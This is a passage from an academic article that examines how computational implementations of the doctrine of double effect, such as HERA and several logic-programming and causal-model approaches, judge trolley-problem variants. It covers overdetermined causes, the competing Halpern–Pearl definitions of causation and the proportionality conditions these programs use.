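Pereira and Saptawijaya's program also checks triple effect, under which it permits diverting the trolley in Loop. The check adds two counterfactuals to the one for double effect. The first is that if the man had not been on the side track, the trolley would not have hit him. This is true, since setting Man on side track to 0 makes Man hit 0. The second is that if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him. The program rejects this one because nothing in the rules for Loop could explain a push. The man was already on the side track,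 so no deliberate action put him in danger. In Loop-Push the second counterfactual is true, so the program forbids the plan under both triple and double effect.

These answers match what Kamm wanted for Loop, but the program reaches them by checking whether the agent placed the victim on the track, while Kamm considers why the agent turned the trolley. Suppose the bystander in Loop hates the man and turns the trolley to kill him. The program still permits the act because the man was already on the track, but triple effect forbids it because the bystander intends the harm.

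Thomson's surgeon makes the difference plainer. We can write his case with the same kind of rules as Loop:

- Organs removed := Surgeon operates × Visitor in clinic
- Five saved := Organs removed
- Visitor in clinic := 1

The young man came in for his yearly check-up, and nobody lured him there. The counterfactual "If the surgeon had not brought him to the clinic, he would not have lost his organs" fails for the same reason as the one about the push. By the program's reasoning, triple effect should permit the operation. But under Kamm's doctrine, the operation is wrong because the surgeon intends the harm.

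Otsuka describes a case of Derek Parfit's in which the looping track is empty when the agent diverts the trolley. As the trolley goes round, it presses a lever that drops someone from a bridge into its path, and it stops when it hits him. The agent's own act puts the victim on the track, so the program's reason for permitting Loop does not apply. According to Parfit, Kamm nevertheless said in conversation that diverting the trolley would be permissible.

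Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead say that their version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through its clause against harmful means. They describe triple effect as allowing some acts in which harm is a means, provided that the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. Their claim is right in the sense that their version is stricter, so an act that satisfies all its clauses should also satisfy triple effect. But they say they introduce triple effect because it permits acts like turning the trolley in Loop, and the deletion test showed that their means clause would forbid that act. They did not simulate Loop.

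Without the means clause, the program would permit Loop, but it would also permit pushing the man in Footbridge, because the push violates only that clause. To forbid the push while permitting Loop, the program would need a way to determine that the pusher intends the harm and the bystander does not.

### Calculating what the agent intends

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, calculate intentions from a causal model and the agent's utilities. If we leave out their treatment of uncertainty, the test is to take some of an act's effects and suppose that they would happen whatever the agent did. If some alternative would then be at least as good as the act, producing those effects was the point of acting. The agent intends an effect if it belongs to a smallest set that passes this test, meaning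 a set that fails if any of its effects are dropped.

In trolley cases, we count each death as −1. Throwing the switch kills one person in both Switch and Loop, so it scores −1. The table gives the score for refraining when we hold one effect of throwing the switch fixed. The two Loop columns use the two equations from earlier in this section.

| Held in place while the bystander refrains | Switch | Loop, with f := ¬a1 ∨ ¬h | Loop, with Five saved := Man hit |
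|---|---|---|---|
| The five live | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The man is hit and dies | −6 | −6 | −1 |

In Switch, if the five were going to live anyway, refraining would score 0, which beats the −1 for throwing the switch. The bystander therefore intends their survival. If the man were going to die anyway, refraining would leave six people dead, so the bystander would still throw the switch, and he does not intend the death. If both effects were fixed, refraining would score −1, the same as throwing the switch. But fixing the survival of the five is enough by itself to make refraining at least as good, so the pair is not a smallest set.

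With the first Loop equation, the scores are the same as in Switch, and the bystander does not intend to hit the man. With the second, refraining and throwing the switch both score −1. The collision then passes the test for intention by itself, so the bystander intends it.

Both equations make the collision a but-for cause of the rescue, so HERA's condition 4 forbids the act under either. They give different results only when the trolley stays on the main track and the man is hit anyway. If "hit" means that something else strikes him, the trolley carries on into the five and the first equation is right. If it means that this trolley has hit him, the trolley has stopped and the second equation is right. The story doesn't settle which meaning to use, because in it the man is hit only if someone diverts the trolley.

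The outcome is clearer in Footbridge. If the man had fallen off the bridge by accident, the trolley would have hit him and stopped. Standing still would then score −1, the same as pushing, so the pusher intends the collision. With the first Loop equation, the definition therefore separates the pusher from the bystander, as Kamm wanted. It also gives her result for the party, because a host whose friends were going to feel indebted anyway would still have no fun without a party.

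We could build this into HERA by dropping condition 4 and using the calculated intentions in condition 2, which forbids intending anything bad. The new rule would permit throwing the switch in Switch, and in Loop with the first equation. It would forbid pushing the man, as long as one variable covers both the impact and the death. It would also forbid the care robot's lie, because if Mr. Smith would hold the false belief anyway, he would get healthy without the lie. Kamm's defenders want these verdicts, but the one for Loop depends on what the modeler takes "hit" to mean in a situation that cannot arise.

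### What people say about Loop

The objection to double effect also assumes that turning the trolley in Loop is permissible. Otsuka says that most moral philosophers who have given their views in print, or to him in person, agree. But members of the public who took the psychologist Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test split roughly evenly on a case modeled on Loop, Otsuka notes. By comparison, about 90 percent of respondents permitted turning the trolley in Switch, and about 90 percent called it impermissible to shove the man in Footbridge.

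*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) paired Loop with a case designed to isolate the difference between means and side effect. In Loop, the man on the looping track is heavy enough to stop the trolley, and 56 percent of respondents permitted turning it. In the second case, a heavy object on the loop stops the trolley and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. 72 percent of respondents permitted turning the trolley in this case.

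To model the second case, let o be the trolley's hitting the object:

- h := a1
- o := a1
- f := ¬a1 ∨ ¬o

Setting h to 0 leaves f at 0, so the man's death is a side effect and HERA's verdict changes from forbidden to permitted. A utilitarian permits both acts. Approval among respondents rose by 16 percentage points, in the direction double effect predicts. But a majority permitted turning the trolley even when the man's body stopped it, so the distinction between means and side effect did not decide the answer for many respondents.

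*Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2011) found that judgments about Loop also vary with the context in which people consider it. A later article, *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, reports that people in the study rated turning the trolley in Loop as less permissible after reading a case like Footbridge than after reading Switch. Liao and colleagues conclude that this effect undermines the use of intuitions about Loop as evidence.

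If so, Thomson's objection is much weaker, but double effect is not much better supported. The later article reports that several studies found a similar effect for Switch, which people rate as less permissible after a case like Footbridge than when they read it first. Judgments about Switch are part of the evidence for double effect, so this instability also weakens the case for the doctrine. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, Thomson herself came to think that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution. She then held that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in Switch. If she was right, and the extra track makes no difference, he may not turn it in Loop either, so double effect would be right about Loop but wrong about Switch.

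Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) describe an earlier study of theirs in which professional philosophers and other people judged pairs of familiar moral dilemmas, including trolley cases, in different orders. The order shifted the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other participants'.

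## Harms and rescues with more than one sufficient cause

HERA forbids turning the trolley in Loop because the five would die if the trolley missed the man. That calculation works only if nothing else would stop the trolley. An overdetermined effect has more than one sufficient cause, so it would still occur if any one of them were removed. The but-for test therefore counts none of them as a cause, and a program that relies on it can fail to detect a harm, a rescue or a means.

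### The man who would drown anyway

HERA's boat dilemma already contains an overdetermined death. Throwing the biggest person overboard (a1) keeps the boat afloat and saves the other three. Lindner and colleagues use three equations:

- c1 := ¬a1 (the boat sinks unless the crew throws him overboard)
- c2 := a1 ∨ c1 (he dies if they throw him overboard or the boat sinks)
- c3 := c1 (the other three die if the boat sinks)

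His death is worth −1 and the three deaths −3, with +1 and +3 for the survivals. The crew intends {a1, ¬c3}.

If the crew throws him overboard, c1 = 0, c2 = 1 and c3 = 0. Lindner and colleagues note that this seems to violate condition 4, the ban on harmful means, but reply that the act is not a but-for cause of his death. They are right about the act, because if we set a1 to 0, the boat sinks and c2 = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so he dies anyway.

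But condition 4 is about whether something bad causes something good, and the act's role in his death does not settle that. To test this, we set c2 to 0 and leave a1 at 1. The boat still floats and the three still live, because c2 does not appear in the equation for c1 or c3. His death would therefore be a side effect even if the act did cause it.

A harm that nobody could have avoided can still be a means. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner and colleagues describe an abstract case where an action has two effects, p and a harm h. An automatic event then produces the goal only if p and h are both present or both absent, and it makes h true either way. The agent can't prevent h by doing nothing, but h is still a means by their test because the goal would fail if the action produced p without h.

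Condition 5 depends on what the act causes, because HERA adds up only those consequences. Under the but-for test, the act does not cause his death, so the total is 3. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's wider definition of causation lets us hold some variables at their actual values while we change others. If we hold c1 at 0, so that the boat stays afloat, and set a1 to 0, then c2 = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. The act now counts as a cause of his death, and the total falls to −1 + 3 = 2, but the crew are still permitted to throw him overboard.

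On a smaller boat, the verdict would depend on the definition. Suppose there is only one other passenger, whose death is worth −1 and survival +1. The but-for total is 1, so HERA permits the act. The wider definition gives −1 + 1 = 0, so the act fails condition 5, and the crew must let both people drown. A utilitarian would throw the man overboard, since one death is better than two. In a footnote, Lindner and colleagues dismiss Halpern's wider definitions as irrelevant to their purposes.

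The choice corresponds to a dispute about what it means to harm someone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts counterfactual accounts, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, with causal accounts, on which a decision harms her if it causes her harm. The crew harms the man on a causal account that uses the wider definition, but not on a counterfactual account.

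### Two variants of Loop

The variants of Loop in this section are invented to test the definitions, and the verdicts come from applying them by hand. In every variant, each death on the looping track is worth −1, the five deaths are worth −5, and the bystander intends to save the five.

In the variant called Pair, two large people stand side by side on the looping track. The trolley would hit both at once, and either body alone would stop it. Let h1 and h2 be the trolley's hitting and killing each person:

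- h1 := a1
- h2 := a1
- f := ¬a1 ∨ (¬h1 × ¬h2)

The five die if the bystander leaves the trolley on the main track or if it hits neither person. If he throws the switch, h1 = h2 = 1 and f = 0 ∨ (0 × 0) = 0. Setting h1 to 0 gives f = 0 ∨ (1 × 0) = 0, so the five still live. Setting h2 to 0 instead gives the same result. Neither death is a but-for cause of the rescue, so the action passes condition 4. The total is −1 − 1 + 5 = 3, and HERA permits throwing the switch.

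With one person on the loop, HERA forbids throwing the switch. With a second victim there, HERA permits it and so agrees with utilitarianism, which scores throwing the switch at 3 and refraining at −3. A third or fourth person would not change HERA's answer, but with five people on the loop, the total is 0 and the act fails condition 5.

In Boulder, there is again one man on the loop, but a boulder lies further along. If the trolley missed the man, it would hit the boulder and stop. With b for the trolley's hitting the boulder, the equations are:

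- h := a1
- b := a1 × ¬h
- f := ¬a1 ∨ (¬h × ¬b)

The man's body stops the trolley, so b = 0. If we set h to 0, then b becomes 1 and f = 0 ∨ (1 × 0) = 0. The five live either way, so HERA permits throwing the switch here too.

The verdict on Pair is worse than the verdict on Boulder. In Pair the rescue still cannot work without a human body in the way, and the bystander now kills two people instead of one, so nobody who forbids the act in Loop has a reason to permit it in Pair. In Boulder the bystander's plan does not need the man. If he vanished, the boulder would save the five, so turning the trolley passes Thomson's vanishing test. A defender of double effect might well want a repair that changes the verdict on Pair but not the one on Boulder.

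### Removing several harms together

Pereira and Saptawijaya met the problem in a case where two allied countries carry out a joint terror bombing. As structural equations, their rules are:

- Civilians killed by A := Terror bombing
- Civilians killed by B := Terror bombing
- Enemy terrorized := Civilians killed by A ∨ Civilians killed by B
- War ends := Enemy terrorized

If we cancel only the deaths that country A causes, country B's bombs still terrorize the enemy and the war still ends. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore treat the bombing as the joint action of a single agent and test the sentence "If civilians had not been killed by A and B, the war would not have ended." If we set both death variables to 0, the enemy is not terrorized and the war continues, so the deaths together are a means to ending the war and the bombing is impermissible.

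The same method works on Pair. If we set h1 and h2 to 0 together, f = 0 ∨ (1 × 1) = 1 and the five die, so throwing the switch is forbidden.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's procedure leaves Boulder permitted. One could try the sentence "If the trolley had hit neither the man nor the boulder, the five would not have been saved", but the procedure first explains how every event in the "if" clause came about. The trolley never hit the boulder, so there is nothing to explain and the procedure rejects the sentence.

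Unfortunately, the same restriction makes the procedure permit a case that resembles Pair. In Queue, a second large man stands where the boulder was, so that h2 := a1 × ¬h1. The trolley hits the man in front and stops. Cancelling that collision sends the trolley into the man behind, and the five still live. The two collisions cannot both occur, so the procedure cannot test them together. It permits the rescue even though the rescue depends on the trolley hitting somebody.

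Testing harms jointly also takes more work. Pereira and Saptawijaya chose the pair by hand. A program that had to find such groups itself would need to check every combination, which means 2ⁿ − 1 checks for n harms, or 1,023 for ten.

### Holding the backup fixed

The Halpern–Pearl definition deals with backups such as the boulder more directly. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified a definition that he and Pearl had published in 2001 and updated in 2005. All three versions have the same outline. An event or group of events, X = x, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

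1. X = x and φ both happened;
2. φ would not have happened if X had taken some other value, x′, under certain permitted assumptions about the other variables;
3. no smaller part of X = x satisfies the first two clauses.

The versions differ in which assumptions clause 2 permits. Halpern's 2015 version permits only the assumption that some set of variables W keeps its actual values w. The clause then requires that [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, meaning that φ fails when we set X to x′ and hold W at w. If W is empty and X is a single variable, this is the but-for test.

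Halpern's example is a version of the rock-throwing puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first:

- Suzy hits := Suzy throws
- Billy hits := Billy throws × ¬Suzy hits
- Bottle shatters := Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

As in the earlier version, Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we can hold "Billy hits" at 0. If we then cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle without it, whatever else we hold fixed.

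Boulder has the same structure, with the man in Suzy's place and the boulder in Billy's. We hold b at its actual value of 0 and set h to 0, which gives f = 0 ∨ (1 × 1) = 1. The collision with the man is therefore an actual cause of the rescue. If condition 4 used this definition, HERA would forbid throwing the switch in Boulder and, for the same reason, in Queue.

Pair is harder for the 2015 definition. The trolley did hit both people, so when we cancel one collision, we may not suppose that the other did not happen. Neither collision is therefore a cause by itself, but the two together are. Halpern calls each one "part of a cause", which he thinks is often what people mean by a cause in ordinary speech. HERA's condition 4 tests one consequence at a time, so replacing the but-for test with the 2015 definition would still leave Pair permitted. To forbid Pair, the rule would also have to exclude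 any harm that is part of a cause of something good.

The 2001 and 2005 versions do not need this addition. They allow us to suppose that a variable had a different value from its actual one, provided that the outcome would still have happened with the suspected cause in place. In Pair, we can suppose that the trolley missed the second person. The rescue then depends on the collision with the first person, so that collision is a cause by itself. The same reasoning applies to the collision with the second person.

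The freedom to suppose that people acted differently can also make the wrong event count as a cause. Mark Hopkins and Pearl described a case in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun causes the death, because we may suppose that B shot and C did not. The 2005 version avoids this result by requiring us to check also what happens if only some of the suppositions hold. If C does not shoot and B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives even though A has loaded the gun. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) reports that the original definition also gives the right answer if one chooses the right variables.

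### What the wider definition costs

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions. Anything that HERA forbids under condition 4 would therefore stay forbidden, and the new definition could only add prohibitions. It would add one in Boulder, and that prohibition needs a defense.

One could argue that the bystander saved the five by means of the man's body, because it stopped the trolley. But the bystander did not need the man, and would have done the same thing if the loop had held only the boulder. Philosophers distinguish two concepts of causation, production and dependence. The collision with the man produced the rescue, but the rescue did not depend on it, because the boulder would have stopped the trolley anyway. Anyone who builds double effect into a program has to decide which kind of causation makes something a means.

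The calculation also describes something that could not happen. To show that the man's body saved the five, we imagined a trolley that misses him and then fails to hit a boulder lying across the track. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, reject the Halpern–Pearl approach partly for this reason. They quote Halpern's admission that fixing a variable in this way is "sort of violating the way the world works", though he said he needed it to get the right results.

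On the other hand, the wider definition can rescue an act that the but-for test wrongly forbids. Suppose that in Switch a second bystander will throw the switch if the first one doesn't. Let s be the second bystander's throwing it:

- s := ¬a1
- c1 := a1 ∨ s (the workman dies if either throws it)
- c2 := ¬a1 × ¬s (the five die if neither does)

If the first bystander throws the switch, the workman dies and the five live. If we set a1 to 0, the second bystander steps in and the result is the same, so the first bystander's act is not a but-for cause of the death or the rescue. The total for condition 5 is therefore 0, and the act is impermissible under HERA merely because someone else is ready to throw the switch. A utilitarian permits the act, since one person dies either way. If we hold s at 0, the act causes both the death and the rescue, the total is −1 + 5 = 4, and the act is permissible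 under HERA again.

The search for variables to hold fixed can be long. With ten available, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets to try for each suspected cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the 2015 definition with two explicit lists, one of suspected causes and one of variables that may be held fixed. In its example, Alice is refused a loan because of her gender, which prevents her credit from being considered. The refusal depends on her gender only if one holds fixed the failed check in between. A double-effect program could use similar lists, but it would return "permitted" if the modeler left the boulder off the second list.

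### A gap in the track

The wider definition has a more serious problem, which we can see by removing the boulder and a length of rail. In Gap, there is one man on the looping track, and beyond him a section of track is missing. A trolley that missed him would leave the rails long before it reached the five. This is really Switch with a misleading side track, and anyone who permits the act in Switch should permit it here. We can write:

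- h := a1
- g := 1 (there is a gap)
- f := ¬a1 ∨ (¬h × ¬g)

The last equation is the same as in Pair, with g in place of h2. The 2001 and 2005 definitions allow us to suppose that the track was intact, and the rescue would then depend on the collision with the man. They therefore class the collision as a cause of the rescue, and HERA would forbid throwing the switch. Under the 2015 definition, the collision and the gap together are a cause, so the collision is part of a cause. The addition needed to forbid the act in Pair also forbids it in Gap.

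If a modeler leaves out the gap and writes f := ¬a1, the verdict is "permitted", as in Switch. That equation is also true of the story, because a trolley on the side track cannot reach the five. Including a true detail that has no effect on the outcome is therefore enough to make the verdict differ from utilitarianism's.

Boulder can take the same form. If the modeler records only that the boulder is there (B := 1) and leaves out whether the trolley hits it, then f := ¬a1 ∨ (¬h × ¬B). Under the 2015 definition, the collision with the man is no longer a cause by itself, so a program that checks one harm at a time changes its answer from "forbidden" to "permitted". *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) shows that the choice of variables also matters in the rock-throwing example under the 2005 definition. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's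 and Billy's throws are both causes. If the model also includes variables for whose rock hits the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause.

So the same equation can describe a second victim, an untouched boulder and a missing rail. A test that uses only the equations and the actual values, and treats every variable alike, cannot give different verdicts on them. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from cases of this kind that causality must involve more than structural equations. He added defaults, which describe what normally happens. If a double-effect program used defaults, the modeler would also have to judge what is normal, and that judgment could decide the verdict.

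### Following the events

Berreby and colleagues designed their event-chain program to avoid but-for reasoning about causes, and it does forbid turning the trolley in Pair. The program places people in groups, so a single crash can kill both people on the loop. As in Loop, this crash prevents the crash with the five. The program also forbids turning if the two people form separate groups and the trolley hits both at once, because each crash ends the trolley's run along the loop.

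The program also forbids the act in Boulder, but for a reason that conflicts with its intended design. It counts an event as prevented only if all the event's other preconditions hold, which is meant to guarantee that the event would otherwise have happened. In Boulder, the crash would not have happened, since the boulder would have stopped the trolley. The rule does not detect this because it checks only the preconditions of the final crash, which are that the trolley and the five are on the same section of track, and not whether the trolley could have reached that section.

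The same flaw appears in Gap. Suppose the modeler specifies that the trolley can move from one section of track to the next only if the rail is intact. When the program traces what might have happened, it still links each section to the next, whether or not the rail is there. It therefore counts killing the man as preventing a crash that was physically impossible, and it forbids the act.

Sarmiento and colleagues continue this line of work with a more careful definition of causing, based on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under this test, a condition is a cause of a result if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Their main example has two factories, one making speakers and the other medicines. Either factory's wastewater would pollute a lake enough to leave a village without drinking water. If both start production at the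 same time, neither is a but-for cause of the harm, but both are causes under the NESS test because each belongs to its own sufficient set. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it alone is the cause, because the lake is already too polluted when the second discharge arrives.

Sarmiento and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a trolley case in which a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley turns. A program that only compares the beginning of the story with the end attributes the extra death to the person who diverted the trolley. Sarmiento and colleagues' own program counts an event's effect only if the event changed something. The man was already dead when the trolley reached him, so the shot caused his death and the trolley did not. The but-for test also implies that the person who diverted the trolley didn't cause the death, but it implies the same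 about the hitman, because without the shot the trolley would have killed the man.

The NESS test is also used in *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a way to audit harms in systems with many autonomous agents. *AUDITA* adopts the NESS test as its legal standard and bases its own test on the distinction between dependence and production.

Rescues are a problem for Sarmiento and colleagues' definition, under which the cause of a continuing state is whatever last brought it about. The five are alive when the story begins and stay alive, so the cause of their being alive lies before the story starts. Neither throwing the switch nor hitting anyone causes their survival, so no harm can be a means to it. A double-effect rule built on this definition alone would permit turning the trolley in Loop and all its variants, and under that rule Footbridge would involve no harmful means either. Sarmiento and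 colleagues say that ethical reasoning seems to require a separate relation of preventing, which they leave to future work.

A modeler might try to avoid this problem by making "the trolley has stopped" the good effect. Both collisions in Pair would then cause it, as would the collision with the man in Boulder. But if the trolley also stops when it hits the workman in Switch, as it does in Berreby and colleagues' model, his death becomes a means too. The program would then forbid Switch, the case that double effect is best known for permitting.

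### Deleting harms from a plan

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* extends HERA's approach to sequences of actions, where the same effect can easily have two sources. Lindner and colleagues imagine a plan that switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. The object stops being visible only if "the room is lit" is deleted from the effects of both actions. But a rule that always deleted every occurrence of an effect would fail for a plan that presses a toggle switch twice, because removing both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while removing just one changes it.

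Their test therefore tries every subset of the plan's actions, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million subsets. A harmful fact is a means if, for some subset, deleting that fact from the effects of those actions makes the goal fail. They prove that checking a plan this way is co-NP-complete, so no known method can check every plan in time that grows only polynomially with the plan's length.

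The test would handle the lamp and the candle, but not the two people in Pair. It deletes the same fact from several actions, but "the first person is dead" and "the second person is dead" are different facts. Deleting either leaves the other person's body to stop the trolley. If the modeler instead used the single fact "someone on the loop is dead", the test could remove both deaths at once, so the verdict would depend on how the modeler worded the facts.

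There is an earlier obstacle, however, because the test deletes effects only from the agent's own actions. In the published model of Switch, pulling the lever changes only the lever. The trolley then moves by itself, and its movement kills the man. If we extend this model to Loop, the man's death is not among the effects of pulling the lever, so the test cannot delete it. His death therefore doesn't qualify as a means, even when he is alone on the track. The test works in Footbridge because the model makes the man's death an immediate effect of the push.

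### Comparing the repairs

The table gives the verdict on throwing the switch under each version of the means condition. A utilitarian permits throwing the switch in every column. The Boulder column uses the model that includes b. The last row is a rule suggested by the comparison.

| Means condition | Loop | Pair | Queue | Boulder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test, as in HERA | forbidden | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
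| Harms that occurred, removed jointly | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Halpern–Pearl 2015, one harm at a time | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Halpern–Pearl 2015, counting parts of causes | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Halpern–Pearl 2001 and 2005 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
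| Berreby and colleagues' event chains | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Sarmiento and colleagues' causes of survival | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Plan test, extending the published Switch model | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| No other person may be hit instead | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

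Overdetermination affects explanations as well as verdicts. Lindner and Möllney found that when pulling a lever causes two deaths, and either death alone is enough to make the action impermissible, HERA's method of picking out a single reason for the verdict yields none.

Not all recent ethical reasoners use the wider definitions. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) uses a causal operator that it describes as weaker than Halpern's definitions, and leaves it to future work to adapt those definitions.

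The rule in the last row combines two of the repairs. We cancel the harm we are testing, hold every other harm at 0 except the one the agent is trying to prevent, and let everything else follow its equations. In Pair and Queue nobody on the loop is hit, so f = 1 and the five die. The five live in Boulder, where the trolley misses the man and hits the boulder, and in Gap, where it leaves the rails. This amounts to Thomson's vanishing test with everyone on the loop removed, and it needs only one calculation for each harm.

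The rule would still have the same difficulty with the toggle switch, where removing two things together hides the effect of removing one. It would also depend on what the modeler counts as a harm. Suppose the backup on the loop is an empty wagon instead of a boulder, and the modeler assigns −1 to its destruction on a scale where a death is −100. The rule now holds the collision with the wagon at 0 too, so the trolley misses the man, passes the wagon and kills the five. The man's death therefore counts as a means, and the rule forbids throwing the switch. If the modeler instead assigns 0 to the wagon's destruction, the rule permits throwing the switch.

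## How proportionality is checked

An act that uses nobody as a means can still do too much harm for the good it achieves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The patient's death may be only a side effect of relieving the pain, but the relief is far too small a good to justify it.

Philosophers have used "proportionality" for two different demands. The first is that the good must be weighty enough to justify the harm. Mangan's list requires a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the harm, and the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* says that the good must be desirable enough to compensate for it. But Aquinas condemned a defender who uses "more than necessary violence", and how much is necessary depends on the defender's other options. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* similarly says, under right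 intention, that an agent who can attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Walzer argued that agents must even accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm they cause.

The programs that apply double effect use different methods to weigh good against harm, but none checks for a less harmful option. The test cases and calculations below are new unless they are credited to a named paper.

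### Where zero lies

HERA requires the utilities of everything an act causes to add up to more than 0. Throwing the switch passes with −1 + 5 = 4, but HERA forbids it if the survivals are worth 0 instead of +1 and +5.

HERA can forbid throwing the switch even when survival has positive value. Suppose each death is worth −1 and each survival is worth s. Throwing the switch causes one death and five survivals, so HERA's total is −1 + 5s, which is above 0 only if s is greater than 1/5. If a modeler thinks death is ten times as bad as survival is good, s is 0.1, the total is −0.5, and HERA forbids the act. (HERA accepts only whole numbers, so the modeler would enter −10 and 1.) The utilitarian scores are −1 + 5s for throwing the switch and s − 5 for refraining. Throwing it scores higher by 4 + 4s, so the utilitarian comparison favors it whenever s isn't negative.

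The utilitarian verdict is more stable because it depends on how the options compare with each other. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change their order, but it can move an option from one side of 0 to the other.

Requiring a total above 0 can also forbid killing in self-defense, which Aquinas permitted in the case that began the doctrine. Suppose a man can survive an attack only by striking a blow that kills the attacker. If both lives have equal value, the attacker's death counts as −1 and the defender's survival as +1. The total is 0, so HERA forbids the blow. The modeler can permit it by giving the defender's survival a higher value, but needs a reason for doing so, such as the attacker's guilt.

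In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner and colleagues instead add up everything in the final state. They describe this condition as a weaker form of utilitarianism, because the good must outweigh the bad but the result need not be the best available. Under this condition, unrelated facts can change the verdict. Suppose the model of Switch also records that an earthquake elsewhere has killed 100 people, worth −100. Pulling the lever now scores 4 − 100 = −96, so it becomes impermissible. An unrelated good can also make an impermissible action permissible. If pulling the lever would save one person and kill three, it scores 1 − 3 = −2 and fails. Adding a nearby town of 100 living people, worth +100, raises the score to 98, and the action passes. Neither fact would change a utilitarian's verdict, because it adds the same amount to every option. HERA's original sum would not change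 either, because it leaves out whatever the agent did not cause.

The program behind the smart home also counts consequences that the agent did not cause. According to the condition Dennis and Fisher print, it adds the utilities of all the consequence variables that are true and assigns no value to the absence of a consequence. If we enter Switch with only the two death variables, throwing the switch makes one of them true and scores −1. To count the rescue as a benefit, the modeler must add a variable such as "the five are safe", like the smart home's safety variable.

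### A threshold above zero

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require an act's net utility to exceed a positive number, γ. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* uses γ = 0.5, and *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) repeats the requirement without specifying a number. Their formula goes through each moment from just after the act until a chosen horizon, H. At each moment it adds the utilities of the states that the act starts and subtracts the utilities of those it ends. With μ(f, y) for the utility of state f at moment y, the condition is:

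Σ from y = t + 1 to H of [Σ μ(f, y) for states started − Σ μ(f, y) for states ended] > γ

In the simulations, a person's being dead has a value of −1 and everything else has a value of 0. Starting a death adds −1 to the sum. Ending a death would add 1, because its −1 would be subtracted, but nobody is dead when the agent acts and nobody comes back to life. The sum therefore can't exceed 0, which is less than γ (0.5), so even an act that saved everyone and harmed no one would fail.

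Yet Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that switching the trolley complies with the doctrine and that pushing fails only the means clause, so both acts must have passed this test. They probably compared each act with doing nothing. They simulated each scenario with and without the action, and they say the simulations help to compute the net utility, but not how. If the agent does nothing, P1 and P2 die, for a score of −2. If the agent switches the trolley, only P3 dies, for a score of −1. The difference is −1 − (−2) = 1, which exceeds 0.5. We get the same answer if we stretch "states ended" to include deaths that the act prevents.

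This comparison removes HERA's difficulty with zero, because a survival worth 0 is still better than a death worth −1. But the verdict now depends on the unit of measurement, whereas HERA's threshold of 0 gives the same verdict in any unit. If each death counts as −0.1, the difference shrinks to 0.1 and switching fails the check, unless the modeler also reduces γ.

The result also depends on the horizon, because the formula counts a death again at every moment. Suppose the trolley moves one position per step and a person counts as dead from the step at which it reaches him. In the push scenario, P3 dies at step 3. Without the push, P1 would die at step 4 and P2 at step 5.

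| Horizon | Score with the push | Score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Step 5 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Step 6 | −4 | −5 | 1 |

Pushing is therefore disproportionate up to step 5 and proportionate from step 6. The difference then grows by 1 at every step, so it eventually exceeds any γ. Even γ = 100 would rule out the push only until step 106. A longer horizon thus makes the proportionality test easier to pass. Counting each death once would avoid this problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's claim that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine does hold for the clauses that rule out intended harms and harmful means, because an act must satisfy those clauses at every moment up to the horizon.

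### One group against another

Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program compares one bad event with one good event, rather than adding up totals, and forbids an act if the bad event involves more people. They print this rule only for cases where the act causes both events. Switch needs a version that compares a harm the act causes with a harm it prevents. They say the full program requires such a version, but they do not print it. By analogy, it should forbid throwing the switch if the crash this causes involves more people than the crash it prevents.

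In their scene, the crash on the side track involves one person and the one on the main track involves five. The act passes because 1 is not greater than 5. They report that swapping the numbers makes the act impermissible, as this version of the rule predicts. A tie also passes, because they require only that the good be "at least equivalent" to the harm. Their program could therefore permit the fatal blow in self-defense, which HERA forbids when the two lives have equal value.

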